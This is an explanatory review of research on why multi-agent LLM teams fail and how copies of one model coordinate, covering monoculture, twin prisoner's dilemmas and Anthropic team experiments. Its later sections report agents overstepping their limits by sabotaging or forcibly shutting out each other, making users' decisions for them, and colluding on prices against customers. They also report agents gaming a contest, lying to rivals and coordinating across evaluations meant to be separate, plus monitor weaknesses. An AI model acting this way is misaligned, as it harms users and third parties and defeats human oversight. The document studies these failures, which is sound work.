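*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agent teams at work, and researchers often use this list to describe such failures. The full collection has more than 1,600 labelled records from seven systems for running agent teams. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all of which are now old.

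The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that about 42 per cent of failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 per cent arose between agents, and the remaining 21 per cent or so came from poor checking or from stopping at the wrong time. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists not sharing critical data and disregarding another agent's contribution among the failures between agents. Only failures between agents are strictly about coordination, since vague instructions and poor checking can also cause a single agent to fail.

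Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone wouldn't remove these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Later evidence doesn't settle whether they were right. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and attributed 32 per cent of failures to problems between agents. That is slightly less than the 37 per cent above, but the tasks were different, and neither share measures how often teams fail overall. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models used to judge the same failed run can disagree about its cause, so small differences in such percentages mean little.

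Albayaydh and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that agents have improved less at coordination than at narrower skills, such as choosing the right tool. But only two of the 27 papers they reviewed were mainly about coordination, and their figures on coordination come from Cemri and colleagues' study of older models.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent had private documents and tools, and could look up its colleagues in a directory. Some scenarios involved competition, but in others, such as preparing a legal document, all the agents had the same aim.

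In the legal tasks, the lead agent often contacted nobody unless its instructions said that a colleague held a missing document. In an antitrust case, one lead agent reported that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. A colleague listed in the directory had the report, but the agent had never asked. Lead agents also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, more often in larger teams. These mistakes closely resemble three on the 2025 list: failing to ask for clarification, stopping too early and checking poorly. Newer models therefore still make them, but only a test of old and new models on the same tasks could show whether they do so less often.

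Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim, and many of the failed pairs in the puzzle experiments accepted an answer without recalculating it. These findings seem to count against Khatua and colleagues' suspicion that coding agents coordinate badly because training has made them too reluctant to believe what they can't verify. Khatua and colleagues' advice doesn't depend on that explanation. They recommend that agents paste the actual line of code into a message instead of describing it, so that the partner has something exact to compare with its own work.

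## What changes when the agents are copies of one model?

In many of these experiments, an agent's partners were copies of the same model. People on a team bring different habits and guesses to a problem, but copies share all their training and often their instructions. They differ only in what each has seen and in the randomness of their answers. If a copy can count on its partner to make the same choice, cooperating may be the better choice even in a one-shot dilemma. But copies may also all make the same mistake, or all pick the same task and leave the others undone.

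### How alike do copies choose?

In November 2025, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a letter and nine other kinds of thing (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). Under the first rule, any valid answer would do. Under the second, players earned a reward only if their answer matched another player's, and under the third, only if it differed. Each model played with copies of itself, while people played with each other.

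| How often two players gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer will do | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

People and models both adjusted in the right direction, but copies were much better at matching and much worse at differing. The same tendency explains both results. If a model gives each possible answer with probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, two copies answering independently agree with probability:

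$$p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2$$

If a model answers Paris 80 per cent of the time and Tokyo 20 per cent of the time, two copies of it will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They will therefore succeed 68 per cent of the time when they need to give the same answer, but only 32 per cent of the time when they need to give different ones. If each copy instead chose evenly among the 26 letters of the alphabet, they would agree only 4 per cent of the time, but models are poor at choosing randomly. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 93 per cent of the time even when only different answers earned a reward.

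Comparing people with copies of one model exaggerates the difference, because 50 answers from one model are more like 50 answers from one person than answers from 50 people. Pairs of different models are a fairer comparison, and they still agreed 36 per cent of the time when they had no reason to, more than twice as often as people did.

Agreement between agents can worsen results even when they don't need to divide up work. In a hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms use AI agents to screen them. If one agent judges CVs and the other judges cover letters, 73 per cent of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both agents judge the same document, they misjudge the same people, and the share falls to 69 per cent.

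### If my copy will do what I do

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so under standard game theory even identical players should defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the game between identical players the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. If two copies are certain to choose alike, neither can exploit the other, so they get 2 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect.

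Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has a reason to cooperate because its copy will probably make the same choice. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Its choice doesn't affect what its copy does at the same moment, so it should defect. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should also treat its choice as evidence. If it cooperates, its copy is probably cooperating too, so cooperation has the better expected result.

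In August 2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested whether nine models would cooperate or defect when told in the prompt how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at a similarity between 60 and 80 per cent.

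The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, reasoning in one response that defection was the better choice for both players and that both would therefore choose it. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at higher levels.

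The six models might simply have treated "similar" as a friendly word. Changing the payoffs tests this. As before, let *s* be the chance that the other player copies one's choice. If that player otherwise defects, and mutual cooperation earns *R* points each instead of 2, cooperating is better when:

$$s > \frac{1}{R}$$

The threshold is 50 per cent when *R* is 2, 20 per cent when it is 5 and 10 per cent when it is 10. When the researchers raised the payoffs in this way, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once similarity reached just 10 to 30 per cent. Their written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and hardly mentioned the group's welfare, which suggests that their choices depended on what cooperation would earn them.

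The same calculation doesn't explain the results with three players. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a point loses half a point, but gets half a point back from each of the two others who copies the choice, so the expected gain is *s* − ½. The threshold is again 50 per cent, yet only Gemini cooperated at high rates above it. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. The researchers point out that at 50 per cent similarity both other players copy a player's choice only a quarter of the time, but a contributor also gets half a point back when only one of them does.

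Cooperation also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave a percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0 per cent difference, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen often cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

A similarity score is useful only if it predicts how the other player will behave. The researchers told models that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and, as a control, random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated when scores were high, even if the scores came from coins or dice. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Anyone who can invent a high score could therefore persuade some models to cooperate and then exploit them.

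In real tests, models agreed so often on moral questions that scores based on them achieved 73 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with only 2 per cent for scores from a difficult exam on which the models gave different answers. The researchers rank the best of these scores alongside contracts and mediation, but they seem to compare the scores' results in the prisoner's dilemma with averages across four games for the other two methods. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation and contracts did slightly better than the scores in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

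Agents that can judge similarity from experience may not need a score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents that plan ahead settled consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They explain this with an alternative to the Nash equilibrium, the *embedded equilibrium*, in which an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what a similar partner will do.

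### Does knowing that the partner is a copy help?

Telling a model who its partner is has less predictable effects than giving it a similarity score. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different models play a 20-round public goods game, and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. Being told this lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points out of 10 when both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, but raised it by 3.0 points when both had instructions to maximise their own payoff.

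These differences mostly disappeared in a second experiment, shrinking to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more. Long and Teplica had also reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and stopped asking for reasoning, so any of these changes could explain the smaller effects.

Even agents that want the same outcome can do worse if they think they are copies. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can reveal the animal at a cost of 5, which guarantees a total of 5, or switch a light on or off for free. But the players have never agreed on what the light means. If the guesser interprets it correctly with probability *q*, using the light earns more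 than revealing the animal only when:

$$10q - 10(1-q) > 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Without an agreed meaning, *q* is about one half, so the pair should spend the 5 points. GPT-5.2 did so about 75 per cent of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so about 5 per cent of the time. Instead, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

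Hayler and colleagues suggest that the models assumed the light had a "natural" meaning that a copy would share, but did not consistently give it the same meaning. Gemini 3 Pro, however, consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with copies of itself but badly with other models. Giving all the agents a shared statement of general principles for coordination made them consistently choose the safe option.

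### When copies have to do different things

If two identical agents must take different tasks, both may choose the same one because they reason the same way. If they then reconsider in the same way, their choices clash again. *Theory of Scene*, published in September 2026, calls this the *symmetry trap*. Riedl's number-guessing groups faced the same problem.

To study the trap, the researchers had two copies of Qwen3.5-35B clear eight targets in ten steps without communicating. In one version, an agent could clear a target only if its partner chose a different one. In the other, both agents had to choose the same target at the same time to clear it.

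Some collisions are unavoidable if both agents choose at random in the same way. With eight targets left, they pick the same one at least one time in eight. If they avoid a collision, six targets are left, then four, then two. Their chance of finishing in four steps without colliding is therefore at most:

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

This limit applies to every model and every level of randomness, as long as nothing makes the two agents choose differently. The extra steps leave room to recover from collisions, but how well the agents did depended heavily on how they reasoned and what they saw:

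| Episodes completed | Must choose different targets | Must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 41% | 97% |
| Ordinary reasoning, one agent's list reversed | 95% | 0% |
| Predicting the partner's choice | 73% | 87% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% |
| Theory of Scene, one agent's list reversed | 99% | 93% |

The agents tended to start at the top of their lists. Identical lists therefore helped them when the task was to meet, but led them to meet even when they should have separated. When one agent's list was reversed, they separated even when the task was to meet.

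Predicting the partner's choice didn't solve the problem. After the first step, agents correctly predicted a copy's next choice over 90 per cent of the time when the two had to meet, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to separate. The copy was also predicting the agent's choice, and either one could make the other's prediction wrong by acting on its own.

In the method the paper is named after, each agent works out from the shared situation whether a target needs one agent or several. If the agents have to separate, they order the targets in a way both can derive, and each takes the share that goes with its role. The roles need only be labels. At the lowest randomness setting, agents using this method completed 0.7 per cent of the episodes in which they had to separate when their descriptions were identical, and 100 per cent when one was called "leader" and the other "follower".

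Labels alone aren't enough, since the agents using ordinary reasoning had them too. Both agents also need the same rule for dividing the work based on their labels. The instructions supply much of that rule, so the experiment shows that copies can follow one but gives little evidence about whether they would invent it.

Making the agents less alike can also help. When one agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, pairs that tried to predict each other completed 84 per cent of episodes across all the versions, compared with 71 per cent for pairs of copies. These versions included one that combined both kinds of target. Pairing the original model with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B brought no significant improvement, which suggests that a different partner helps only if it is also capable.

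Theory of Scene also helped in GovSim, the shared-resource simulation described earlier. Groups of five that used Theory of Scene lasted 85 per cent of the 12 months on average, compared with 26 per cent for groups that used ordinary reasoning.

### Copies in shared work

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported experiments with groups of its Claude models. In an early run of a project to build a computer game, 30 agents started work at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, the agents were free to make anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

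Agents that choose the same name do little harm, but they can cripple a system if they all choose the same way to use a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Even a varied group could flood a queue if each member gains by asking more often, but when the agents are copies, it is less likely that any of them will hold back.

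Copies also failed to benefit from their similarity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although they could talk. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A surprise defection brings a high reward only if the partner doesn't defect too. Evidential reasoning should prevent this mistake, since an agent planning a surprise defection has good evidence that its copy is planning one too.

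The agents did better when the work divided easily. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately, each searching an assigned piece of code, found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. About half of the 266 were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, the two approaches found similar numbers of flaws per unit of computing. The group missed only nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

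Building a game was harder because each agent's code depended on the others'. Anthropic ran teams of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours. Two measures of how they worked together were the share of proposed changes that the team accepted into the common program, and "code sharing", which was how much of the files an agent worked on other agents had written.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned those changes. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

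Every team produced a bad game, so a high acceptance rate isn't evidence of good teamwork. Giving the agents specific roles, or making one the chief executive, made little difference. Labels worked much better in *Theory of Scene*, where the tasks were fixed and visible from the start. The game teams' work kept changing, as it did for the pairs of coding agents.

### Groups that need to pool what they know

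Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts only one agent knew favoured the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

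A trial counted as correct if a majority voted for the better option. Four agents voting at random would reach that majority in 5 of the 16 possible vote patterns, or 31 per cent of the time. After most discussions, the groups therefore performed close to chance or below it. Human groups have the same difficulty, so it isn't unique to copies, and mixed groups of models might do no better.

Agents in the first experiment need to take a lone colleague's evidence seriously, but simply making agents trust one another more would cause a different problem. In another experiment, an agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts and needed to doubt the one that sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 was still right about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

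### When copies receive contradictory orders

Copies can also fail because none of them gives way. Anthropic instructed three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 trials of up to four hours with each model it tested. Copies of every model at first took the other copies' work for deliberate obstruction and began to interfere with it.

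Each trial ended in one of four ways: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one withdrew, all three agreed to a truce, or they never settled the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of trials, whereas most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Some of the truces in trials with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview came after one agent had shut the others out by force and then reversed what it had done.

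A truce may not be what the users wanted either. Some agents stopped and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 trials, however, the agents made the users' decision for them. They held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their orders. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, had looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it would probably win.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

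Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Customers in such a market choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards cost. The sellers face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the others, but they all earn more, and their customers pay more, if nobody does.

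When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competition can also bring identical sellers to the same price. A price that stays well above cost is a clearer sign of collusion.

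Similarity can make such agreements easier to keep. An agent that expects its rivals to do whatever it does has less reason to undercut them, just as it has less reason to defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The paper on similarity scores warns that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and recommends safeguards wherever developers use the scores.

Agents have also cooperated against people's wishes outside economic games. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses an incident that METR investigated, in which OpenAI agents jointly attacked another company. The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 agents using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. Both groups cooperated in settings that their evaluators had meant to keep separate.

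Training agents to work together could make them defer to each other more often. OpenAI believes that training agents to act as subordinates in a team helped cause such deference, according to Anderson. But training agents to resist others has drawbacks too. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to run a business, Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels in a simulated market. Those behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8.

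Anderson also warns that when one copy misbehaves in a situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. A monitor that is also a copy may share the misjudgement it is supposed to catch. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.
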